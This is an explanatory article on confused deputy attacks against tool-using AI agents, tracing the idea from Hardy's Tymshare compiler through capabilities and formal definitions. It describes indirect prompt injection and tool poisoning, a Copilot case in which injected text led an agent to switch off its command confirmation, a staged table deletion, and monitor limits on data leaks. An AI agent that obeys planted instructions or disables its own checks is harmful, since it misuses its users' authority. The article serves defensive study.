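# Confused deputy attacks and lateral movement among an AI agent's tools

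## How an agent gets authority from its tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software. The software gives the model a request, lets it call tools (functions such as reading mail, querying a database or sending a message) and returns the results until the task is complete. An agent needs authority to be useful. In one session, it may be able to open its user's mailbox, change files on the user's computer and write to a company database. In a confused deputy attack, an outsider with no access to the mailbox or the database places text where the agent will read it, and the agent uses its own access on the outsider's behalf. This can lead to lateral movement, an older term from network security for using access to one system to gain access to another.

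The host is the application that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a host through this protocol, either on the user's machine or over the internet.

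### One harmless request

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email from a colleague, Dana, and add the meeting it proposes to the calendar. The host is connected to two MCP servers, one for mail and one for the calendar.

Before the user types anything, the host asks each server what tools it offers. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a design in which the host merges the tools of all connected servers into a single registry for the model. For hosts with hundreds or thousands of tools, the protocol's *Client best practices* describes loading descriptions progressively, so that they arrive later but in the same place.

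The model's context, the text from which it produces its next output, contains both the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds by proposing a call to the mail-reading tool with some arguments, here a search for Dana's latest message. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet, because the model has no password or network connection and can only emit text in a format that the host recognises as a call.

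The host finds the server that offers the tool and sends the call there. It may ask the user for approval first. *Tools*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification dated 28 July 2026, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that hosts show the user its arguments beforehand, but requires neither. Several programming assistants let users switch approval off, as the security firm Trail of Bits noted in *Jumping the line*. Users who are asked are often working at the limit of their knowledge and approve commands they cannot judge.

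The mail server attaches a stored credential and sends the query to the mail provider. The provider checks that the credential is valid and covers reading mail, then returns the message. The host appends Dana's words to the conversation and runs the model again. The model now proposes a call to the calendar tool, with Tuesday at ten as the time. The calendar server uses its own credential and returns a confirmation, which the host adds to the conversation. The model then writes a short summary for the user.

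Dana chose the time of that meeting. Dana has no permission to write to the user's calendar, but the agent used Dana's words to fill in an argument of a call that wrote to it, as the user wanted. An agent could not do this job if it ignored the content of email when choosing its next action. Banning outside text from influencing tool calls would therefore stop most of the agent's useful work as well as the attacks.

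### Where the authority sits

The mail credential in this example is most likely a token that the user granted through OAuth, the standard behind the consent screens that let one service use a person's account at another. These tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. They also tend to allow much more than the task requires. In this case, the token gives the agent access to the whole mailbox when it needed only one message.

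In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers. About 30 percent used OAuth, 29 percent used a fixed key or token, and 41 percent exposed their tools to anyone who connected. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. Of the 119 OAuth servers that the team could test from end to end, 81 also held an authorisation at another service, so a single tool call could use both the host's access to the server and the server's access to the service behind it.

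The host needs no token to use its own rights. An operating system generally lets a program do whatever the user who started it may do, such as reading documents, changing settings or launching other programs. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to whatever a program does without the program specifying which permission it is using. Local MCP servers commonly get the same rights because the host starts them as its own processes. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* advises hosts to warn users about this and to run such servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with only the access they need.

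A flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode shows how much an agent's process rights can matter. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent read a file whose instructions led it to edit a settings file, which turned off the confirmation step for commands. The agent then ran a command chosen by the attacker. The confirmation step offered no protection because the agent had the right to edit the file that controlled it.

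Tool servers also have their own credentials. A server in front of a company database typically reads a username and password from its configuration, connects once and sends every later query under that account. The database checks the account, but it normally receives no information about which user made the request or what the server was installed to do.

These accounts often have far more privilege than they need. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the privileges specified in the setup instructions of 254 public database servers with the operations in their code. For 207 of them (81.5 percent), the instructions specified a higher class of privilege than the code visibly used. Forty-seven servers' instructions specified full administrative control, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three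 tables of metadata. A careful administrator may grant less than the instructions specify, and the comparison leaves out queries built only at runtime. Even so, it is hard to see why most of those 31 servers would need full administrative control.

### One context for every tool

MCP keeps servers apart on the network by having the host open a separate connection to each. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host is responsible for enforcing these limits.

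The separation between servers ends at the model, which receives descriptions and results from every server as text in one context and can call any of them next. As Trail of Bits pointed out, text from one server can therefore lead the model to carry data and requests to another, even if the two servers have no direct connection. In tool poisoning, an attacker places instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before any call.

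Conventional software decides whether to allow an action by checking which principal is behind it, meaning the person, program or organisation whose permissions should apply. It identifies the principal by something that is hard to fake, such as a login session or a cryptographic signature. A sentence in a model's context has no such proof of who is behind it. Hosts do label text by role (system, user, tool), and developers train models to give tool output less weight than the user's words, but the label is just more input, and the model may not act on it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a single mixed context in which models have no built-in, verifiable notion of an instruction's privilege.

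In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how role labels affect models' internal states. They trained simple classifiers on those states, using identical passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested text whose style did not match its label. Style usually had more effect than the label, so text that sounded like a user registered as user text even under a tool label. The classifiers' results also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2 percent where the classifiers found the least confusion about the speaker and 70 percent where they found the most. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models, so it is uncertain how far the results apply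 to them.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in content, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, that an agent will read while doing a task for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the user, the model or the host.

Software engineers solved a similar-looking problem in databases, where attackers once slipped commands into web forms. They used parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

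Models have nonetheless become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, they never succeeded. Even at that low rate, an attacker who can send a hundred thousand hostile emails could succeed many times, and each success would give the attacker as much authority as before.

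### Confused deputies and lateral movement

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The term goes back to Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues weaknesses and attacks, has a D3FEND entry titled *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*. It defines the fault as a program forwarding a request without preserving enough information about who made it, so that the program itself appears to be the source.

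An agent that acts on a hostile email fits that description well. The mail provider receives a valid token from the usual host and has no reason to refuse. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that, since nobody can fix the confusion, designers should limit what a confused agent can do. One rule of thumb, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The rule is simple, but it would have blocked Dana's meeting, because Dana isn't allowed to write to the calendar. Somebody would have to approve the entry, or the host would need a finer rule.

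Lateral movement means going from one compromised component to others by using the access it already has. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes intruders who pivot through several systems and accounts to reach their target. An agent can shorten that route considerably because its host already has connections and credentials for every tool. Text that arrives by email can then influence a database query without the attacker breaking into anything else. The term fits only loosely, though, because it usually refers to an adversary who enters and controls the next system, while an attacker who works through an agent may only get to make one call to it.

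### Theft, misuse and software bugs

Accounts of attacks on agents tend to run together three events that need different repairs.

In credential theft, the attacker obtains a copy of a credential and uses it directly. MITRE ATT&CK has an entry for this use of stolen application access tokens. The owner can revoke the token, a short lifetime limits the damage, and the service's logs may show a connection from an unfamiliar address.

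When a credential is misused, it stays where it is and the attacker never learns it. The agent or the tool server uses it from the usual machine and account, but for a purpose its owner would have refused. Issuing a new token does not prevent this, because the host will hold the new one too. Ma and colleagues staged such a case with a server that was meant to read data for reports but whose account had administrative rights. Hostile text in the context led the workflow to choose an administrative operation, and the database deleted a table of user names and email addresses. The audit log accurately recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account.

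Misuse also differs from exploiting a software bug, where the attacker uses a programming error to make a program do something its developers never meant it to do, often to run the attacker's own code. Developers can fix a bug with a patch, but there may be nothing comparable to patch after a misuse, since the host, the server and the database can all have worked as designed. Ma and colleagues separate the two in their threat model, but note that the database cannot distinguish queries resulting from misuse from legitimate ones sent with the same credential.

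An agent with access to configuration files might send out a password it finds there, leaving the owner to deal with a theft. This risk is realistic, as a survey of database servers found working credentials written into 46 of 254 code repositories.

To counter misuse, Ma and colleagues built a filter that runs on the same machine as the server. An administrator sets a maximum access level for each server process (read, write or administer), and the filter blocks any query above that level before it reaches the database, even if the account would permit it. In their demonstration, the filter stopped the deletion. Across the workloads they measured, it added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6 percent. The filter does not restrict which tables a read-only server can read, so an attacker can still copy the customer list if the account can read it, unless the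 database's own rules or a check on the individual request stops the query.

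## The Tymshare compiler and the idea of capabilities

The compiler that gave the confused deputy its name ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story" with inessential details changed. He places the events "about eleven years ago", or around 1977. Some retellings put them earlier, such as Agent Communications Vault's summary, *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, which says "roughly 1974", but Hardy's text doesn't support that date.

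Tymshare's Fortran compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's team later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the billing file. A user learned its name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had the home files license. Tymshare lost its billing information when the debugging output overwrote it.

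### The fixes Hardy considered

The obvious repair is to have the compiler check file names before it writes, but each version of that check has problems. Refusing any file outside the user's own directory would block users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing anything in SYSX would block people with legitimate access who might want output there, and the directory didn't yet have that name when the programmers wrote the output code. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

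Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was originally correct. It became wrong when the team granted the license for a purpose unrelated to that output. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change was unclear.

Changing the operating system's rules did not work either. Each clause that let programs open a new category of file created holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

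Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. An access control list is attached to a resource and records who may use it and how. If Tymshare had put the compiler on the list for STAT but not on the list for BILL, the billing information would have been safe. But a user could still have entered STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten its own statistics. The compiler has to be able to write to at least one file that its users may not change, and they can always enter that file's name.

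This is why some specialists object to the usual advice about confused deputies. In Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread among capability researchers, Alan Karp argues that least privilege (giving a program only the permissions it needs) solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one. That seems too strong as practical advice, since a narrower permission would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but Karp is right that it would not have removed the fault. Karp gives this definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

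The compiler could instead have checked whether the user had permission to write the file, but it would then have needed to know what every user is allowed to do. Karp notes that in many settings giving a program this knowledge would breach policy or even the law, as with American health records. If the operating system had required both the user and the compiler to have permission, the compiler could not have written its statistics, because it needed the license to write a file that its users could not.

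Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", meaning it could choose which of its two authorities to use for the next request. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission other than file access. Hardy's team found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were scattered through the system.

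### Two masters

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It ran with the permissions of the user who invoked it, plus permissions from Tymshare through the license. The compiler needed Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output. Its programmers knew which authority each write needed, but the operating system gave them no way to specify that authority in a request. A request contained a file name, and the operating system granted the request if any of the compiler's permissions covered that file.

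The license was therefore ambient authority, like the rights a host gets from the user who starts it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), compare such authority to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone judged worthy. Unix file permissions work this way, because a program presents no credential for a file when it tries to open it, and the request succeeds or fails. An AI agent may have many more than two masters. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy.

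### One reference for the name and the permission

At Tymshare, the user named the debugging file, but the permission to write to it came from the company. Hardy's solution is to make the name and the permission inseparable by using a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The idea was not new in 1977. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) traces it to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Hardy had heard of capabilities before the incident and thought them "neat and tidy", but only the loss of the billing file convinced him that they were necessary.

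With capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a capability to STAT, and to nothing else in SYSX, when they installed it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler would write statistics through the operators' capability and debugging output through the user's. It would handle no file names for either task, and the operating system would check no list of permissions, because possession of the capability is the permission. A user who knew the name BILL but held no capability to the file could not give the compiler access to it.

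| Holder | Tymshare's original system | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, from the operators | Permission to write any file in SYSX, including STAT and BILL | A reference to STAT |
| Compiler, from the user | All the user's permissions, and a file name as text | A reference to one output file |
| User | Permissions for the user's own files, and knowledge of the name BILL | References to the user's own files, and none to BILL |

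This also handles the case in which the directory check failed. Someone with legitimate access to a file in SYSX can pass the compiler a capability to it, and the compiler writes its output there without any special rule.

Ordinary systems already contain something close to this. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file on Unix. The command `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it must run with permission to open any file the user might name. The command `cat` can do the same job when the user redirects its input and output. The shell then opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files. `cat` needs only those two references, but Unix still runs it with all of the user's permissions and so doesn't use the protection this design makes possible.

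The same approach can work without asking the user extra questions. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) uses the example of opening a document in Microsoft Word. The user picks a file in a dialog box, typically provided by the operating system, and the system gives Word the file's name. Word then opens the file with the user's permissions. If the system instead opened the file and gave Word only the resulting reference, the user would see the same dialog box, but Word could not access any other file. With a permission prompt for each file, by contrast, people soon learn to click "yes". Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) suggests the equivalent for AI agents, giving them a capability to read one document instead of access to a whole Google Drive.

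All of this depends on references being unforgeable. Anyone can type the name of any file, so a name cannot safely serve as permission. In an object-capability system, a software object can act only on objects it holds references to. It can get a reference by creating the other object, by receiving the reference when it is itself created, or by receiving it later from an object that already has it. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

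Hardy's sketch leaves out part of what a compiler does. In the 2026 thread, Karp asked how the capability version would get permission to read the source code and write the compiled program. Matt Rice, another participant, replied that compilers are an awkward case because source files commonly refer to other files by name. A simple compiler could receive a table that pairs each name with a reference, so that each name could refer only to a file the user had supplied.

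Hardy later worked at Key Logic, which built the KeyKOS operating system around capabilities. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists and performed excellently. The article gives no measurements, and Hardy was the company's senior architect. He also warns that adding capabilities to some existing systems brought more harm from the combined disadvantages than benefit from the combined advantages.

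### Why access lists are not equivalent

People often argue that the difference between access lists and capabilities doesn't matter because both record the same facts. Those facts can be written as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts), a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access list is one column of the table, stored with the resource, and a list of capabilities is one row, stored with the subject.

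Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. They argue that the table is a snapshot and omits the rules by which permissions change, which can alter the security of the whole system. The table also doesn't show which way references point. An access list points from a resource to its subjects, so a program needs a separate way to indicate which resource it wants. Programs usually use a name, which carries no permission. A capability points from the program to the resource, so it can both identify the resource and carry permission to use it.

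Their paper compares systems on seven properties, two of which directly concern confused deputies. "No designation without authority" means that indicating a resource always conveys the authority to use it. Access lists cannot have this property. "No ambient authority" means that a program must select the authority it uses for each access. The first property implies the second, because naming a resource with a capability also selects the authority.

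Suppose the compiler holds ordinary keys instead of capabilities, one for its own records and another that the user supplies for the debugging file. The compiler has no ambient authority, and a careful programmer can use each key for its purpose. But if the user can still indicate a file by name, a careless programmer might have the compiler try every key until one opens it, which puts the billing file at risk again. A capability makes the reference and the permission inseparable, so the user, who has no permission for the billing file, cannot indicate it. For this reason, Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority helps programmers avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee that they will.

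Storing permissions by row is also not enough. The Unix feature called "POSIX capabilities" attaches permissions to running programs, but a program uses them without specifying which ones, and they are a fixed set of broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system. Despite the feature's name, Miller and colleagues group it with access lists as prone to confused deputy problems.

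Other differences are matters of practice. Access lists need a fairly stable set of subjects, so they usually name user accounts, and every program a user starts gets the same rights. Capability systems treat each running program as a separate subject, so two copies of the same program can have different access. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that did this for individual processes, although they accept that the table does not rule it out.

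In another mailing-list exchange, in July 2026, Karp asked for a formal proof that a capability system allows a deputy nobody can confuse (Karp and Miller 2026, *Confused deputy*). Miller called the 2003 argument precise but not formal, and said loosely that it requires the deputy to use only object capabilities to designate things. That condition is hard to meet for programs that also take names, numbers and text from outsiders, and researchers have proved that capabilities alone do not stop every confused deputy attack.

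### Confinement and revocation

Whoever holds a capability can use it, so it might seem that the holder can also pass it to anyone, and that nobody can contain it. W. E. Boebert made an influential version of this objection in 1984. Boebert imagined a system with two levels of secrecy, in which a high-level program may read from the low level but must never write to it. A low-level program copies its capability to write to the low level into a file at that level. The high-level program reads the file, obtains the capability and can now leak secrets to the low level.

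Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. In most capability systems, the operating system or language runtime keeps the two apart, so permission to read a file's data does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. A program also needs a capability to another program before it can pass that program anything, so two unconnected groups of programs cannot create a connection on their own. KeyKOS achieved this kind of confinement in practice, and researchers later formally verified the mechanism in a related system, EROS.

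Boebert's objection does hold for systems where a capability is just a string of bits and nothing else restricts its use. Bearer tokens have the same weakness, since any holder who can send text can send a copy of the token.

Nobody can take a capability back from a program that holds it, so revocation has to work indirectly. A program that wants to lend another program access to a file creates a small forwarding object that passes requests on to the file. The lender gives the borrower a capability to this forwarder and keeps the control that switches it off. When the lender uses that control, the borrower still holds its capability, but requests sent through it no longer reach the file. Anyone to whom the borrower passed the capability also loses access.

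David Redell described this scheme in 1974. It adds a step to each request, but KeyKOS and EROS reduced this overhead by caching where each chain of forwarders led. The lender has to set up the forwarder in advance, and switching it off cannot recall information that the borrower has already copied.

One objection to capabilities is that no central list shows who has access. Habitat Chronicles concedes this but argues that access lists give false comfort because they do not record password sharing. An assistant who has the boss's password can read far more than the boss's calendar, and the logs will show the boss's name. A forwarder can grant access to the calendar alone and record who it was lent to.

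### Cross-site request forgery

The best-known later confused deputy is the web browser. When someone logs in to a website, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and the browser may attach the cookie even though the visitor never asked for the action. The IETF's draft standard *Cookies* (2026) attributes the weakness to ambient authority, because the browser supplies the authorisation for a request whose address the attacker chose. Sites commonly defend against this by putting an unguessable secret in their own forms and rejecting requests without it. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains that the secret turns ambient authority into explicit authority, because the sender must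 supply it with the request. Browsers can also withhold cookies from requests that other sites trigger, though the IETF draft advises developers to keep their other defences. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked cross-site request forgery third, up from fourth the year before.

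## Which confused deputy attacks capabilities can prevent

Capabilities work similarly to the secrets that websites put in their forms, since whoever wants the deputy to act must supply the authority for the action. But a deputy often has good reason to use its own authority, as Tymshare's compiler did when it wrote statistics. An outsider may then influence what the deputy does without supplying any reference.

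In *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. They used it to prove that capabilities prevent some of these attacks but not all.

### A definition based on outcomes

The proofs concern a deliberately small programming language. A program is a sequence of commands, each run with the authority of one principal. Every memory location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if it runs for a principal that ranks at least as high as the owner. The language has separate references for reading and writing, and the security rules cover only writing, so any code that holds a read reference may use it.

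Rajani and colleagues gave this language two alternative sets of rules. The access control rules check authority when code writes. The capability rules check it earlier, so that code can never obtain a write reference it has no authority to use, which is their version of "no designation without authority". They proved that both sets of rules stop code from writing beyond its authority. That doesn't rule out confused deputies, because a compiler that overwrites a billing file is acting within its own authority. The definition therefore has to compare what an adversary can achieve through the deputy with what the adversary could achieve alone.

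Take a program with a gap where the adversary can insert any code, which will run with the adversary's own authority. Fix the initial contents of memory, and list the locations the adversary would like to change. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, in every completed run, each of these locations meets at least one of two conditions:

- No control: the location ends up with the same value whatever code the adversary inserts.
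- Direct write: the adversary could have put that value there without the deputy.

In symbols, let final(*a*, *r*) be the value in location *r* after the whole program has run with adversary code *a* in the gap. Let alone(*b*, *r*) be the value in *r* after the adversary has run code *b* with no deputy. For every *a* that lets the program finish and every *r* on the list, the definition requires:

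∀*a*′: final(*a*′, *r*) = final(*a*, *r*)  or  ∃*b*: alone(*b*, *r*) = final(*a*, *r*)

Here *a*′ also ranges only over code that lets the program finish, so a system can prevent an attack by halting the program before the harmful write. There is no attack on a location if the adversary has no control over it, or if the adversary could have written the value directly and so needed no deputy.

### Explicit and implicit designation

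Rajani and colleagues use a common variant of Hardy's story, in which a compiler keeps a billing file and lets the user choose where to save the compiled program. If the user names the billing file as the destination, the compiler overwrites it. The file's final contents depend on the user's source code, so the no-control condition fails. The direct-write condition also fails, because the user could not have written to the file directly.

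The access control rules allow this attack. Under the capability rules, the user would first need a write reference to the billing file, and the system halts the user's code when it tries to obtain one. Any write reference the user can pass to the compiler is for a location the user could already write to, which satisfies the direct-write condition.

In what Rajani and colleagues call a value attack, the trusted program always writes to the same protected location, but it copies the value from a location the adversary can change. If the adversary puts 42 there, the protected location will contain 42 too. Capabilities don't prevent this, because the program's author gave it the reference to the protected location and it is allowed to use it. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an SQL injection attack through a web server, where the attacker affects what a trusted server writes to its database.

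The adversary can have even less control over what the program writes. In the paper's example of implicit influence, the trusted program reads a true-or-false value that the adversary controls, then writes 41 to a protected location if it is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers come from the program, and the adversary only determines which one it writes. Capabilities don't prevent this either.

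They also describe an attack that depends on the initial contents of memory. One of the adversary's locations already contains a write reference to a protected location, perhaps because of someone's earlier mistake. The capability rules stop the adversary from reading that reference, but the trusted program can read it and use it to write the adversary's value to the protected location.

Rajani and colleagues call the compiler case explicit designation because the adversary supplies the reference. They call the other three cases implicit designation because the deputy can get the reference without the adversary passing it, and the adversary affects what the deputy writes.

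A value attack lets someone with no right to write to a location decide what it contains, whether or not it counts as a confused deputy attack. A defender of capabilities could reasonably say it does not count, because Karp's definition requires someone other than the program's author to have designated the resource, and here the author did. On that view, the fault is poor input checking, which capabilities were never meant to fix.

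### When capabilities are enough

A trusted program can get a write reference to a protected location in three ways: the programmer builds it in, the program reads it from memory, or the adversary passes it. The capability rules prevent only the third.

Rajani and colleagues therefore add two conditions: neither trusted code nor the initial memory may contain a write reference to any location that the adversary wants to change but cannot write directly. They prove that, under these conditions, capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack in their language. The proof is short because trusted code can then never write to those locations. They acknowledge that the conditions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

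Hardy's own repair violates the conditions, because his compiler keeps a reference to the statistics file and users affect the statistics through the programs they compile. Strictly speaking, a user who compiles an unusual program changes a file they have no permission to write. Nobody at Tymshare would have called that an attack, since the file existed to collect such statistics.

### What endorsement is for

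To allow for such cases, Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark a command as endorsed to declare that it intentionally acts on someone else's behalf. The revised definition applies the original test to every unbroken stretch of the program that contains no endorsed command.

In the compiler example, the programmer endorses the command that calculates the charge from the source code and writes it to the billing file. Users are supposed to affect their own bills, for instance by submitting longer programs. The programmer does not endorse the command that writes the compiled program to a location the user chooses, so an attack through that command still meets the definition.

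Endorsement is only a declaration, and the definition does not require it to be wise. A program could still meet the definition if an endorsed command copied a user's text straight into the billing file. Endorsement still helps, because a reviewer knows which few commands to examine.

*A Language for Smart Contracts with Secure Control Flow (Technical Report)* (Yao, Ni and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language built around this idea for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold and transfer money. The researchers trace confused deputy attacks to implicit endorsement, where trusted code accepts an outsider's choice without a programmer having explicitly decided that it should.

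One of their cases is Dexible, a token exchange that an attacker exploited in February 2023. Dexible let customers choose which outside contract would carry out a swap, then called that contract itself. The attacker chose a token contract instead of an exchange, and the token contract transferred Dexible's tokens to the attacker because the request came from Dexible. The attacker supplied the target, so this was explicit designation.

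In SCIF, Yao and colleagues' language, each function's declaration specifies how much trust its caller needs, and a call goes through only if the two contracts agree on that declaration. An exchange chosen by a customer should need only the customer's authority, while a transfer of Dexible's tokens needs Dexible's, so the attacker's call fails. A programmer can still let outsiders influence trusted data, but has to write the endorsement into the code, where an auditor will see it. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) gives a similar formal definition. It checks whether the caller's context had enough trust for the function on each call, whereas Rajani and colleagues compare the final contents of memory.

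### Tracking influence

A system can track where a program's data came from instead of restricting which references the program holds. Rajani and colleagues start from ordinary access control and attach a label to every value the program computes. The label records the lowest level of trust among the sources that contributed to the value. Before each write, the system compares the labels on the value and on the reference with the rank of the location's owner.

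The simpler version, explicit provenance tracking, follows data as the program copies it from place to place. A value from the adversary's location has a low label and cannot go into a protected location, which stops the value attack. The attack through a reference left in memory also fails, because the program read that reference, which also has a low label, from the adversary's location.

Explicit tracking needs weaker conditions than capabilities do. The locations that an adversary can write to may initially contain any references, because whatever the program reads from them will have a low label. The protected part of memory must still contain no references to the protected locations at issue, and trusted code must not have such references built in. This last condition is needed because explicit tracking does not detect implicit influence. The numbers 41 and 42 are constants in the trusted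 program, so both have the highest label even though the adversary chose between them.

Full provenance tracking adds a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch or loop, the system lowers this label to the trust level of the condition, and restores it when the program leaves. Every write outside endorsed code must also pass a check against this label. The write of 41 or 42 now fails because the program reached it through a condition the adversary controlled.

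| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary supplies the reference | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Adversary supplies the value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Adversary affects which branch runs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Protected reference already in the adversary's memory | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |

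Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents confused deputy attacks, except in endorsed code, for any program and initial memory. They say the result holds "unconditionally", but Gallo (2026) points out in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* that this applies only within their small formal language.

To provide this protection, the system has to maintain labels while the program runs, and full tracking is much less efficient than explicit tracking. Both kinds of tracking also halt some harmless programs. If a program with no adversary copies data from a lower-ranked location to a higher-ranked one, both halt it, while the capability rules let it finish. Full tracking also halts a harmless program that merely branches on lower-ranked data, because it enforces noninterference, a stronger property than the definition requires, under which less trusted data may not affect more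 trusted data at all.

Gallo proposes attaching authority to chains of cause and effect instead. Each step in a chain may use only the authority available at every step that directly caused it. If a stranger's request and a trusted program's stored reference both lead to a write, the write can use only authority that both of them have. The proof holds whether the stranger influenced the write through a value, a branch or a reference. But the system has to record every relevant cause and check every protected action. Anyone who wants to combine authority from two sources must also explicitly authorise that exception, which serves much the same purpose as endorsement.

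### An agent that can send messages

Rajani and colleagues do not discuss language models, so applying their distinction to an AI agent is an interpretation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from the operating-system case: the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the chain of authority runs through several people and services, and the adversary's request arrives inside content such as an email. The proofs by Rajani and colleagues assume a program whose branches are fixed in advance, so the distinction carries over to agents without the guarantees.

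A user might give an assistant a tool for sending messages and ask it to deal with an inbox that contains an email from a stranger. If the email names a private file and the host opens any file the user is allowed to open, the case resembles explicit designation. Capabilities would help because the email can contain the file's name but not a reference that grants access to the file.

The message tool is different because the agent already holds it legitimately. If the stranger's email affects the wording of a message, that resembles a value attack. If it affects whether the agent sends a message at all, or which tool it uses, that resembles implicit influence. The recipient's address is also a value if the tool accepts any address. A stricter tool could require a separate capability for each recipient, which would limit the agent to messaging a few people. The stranger could still affect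 what those people receive.

The 2016 definition also does not cover one of the most worrying outcomes, a leak of confidential data. Suppose the agent sends the user's confidential contract to the stranger. This changes only the stranger's own mailbox, where the stranger could have written anything, so the direct-write condition holds and the leak does not count as a confused deputy attack. Rajani and colleagues set out to protect data from unauthorised changes, and keeping data secret requires a separate rule.

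*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for leaks. The paper's system gives each agent a capability that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send to. A monitor outside the model checks every proposed action against the list. If a monitor ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends, and permits a destination that outsiders can see, then it will let the agent send any secret there. This is because the monitor cannot distinguish a harmless message that it permits from one with the same labels that contains a secret.

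Their experiments show the same limit. In 45 attacked workflows with the model Qwen2.5-7B, secrets leaked in 38 without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks came from code reviews, where the agent's legitimate task was to post a public comment. In a separate test, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of five harmless tasks. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models would follow a stranger's instructions, but the proof does not depend on the model.

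The capability also has to be narrow to begin with. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external destination to the permitted list for convenience, 30 of 45 scripted attacks got through, although the monitor worked as before.

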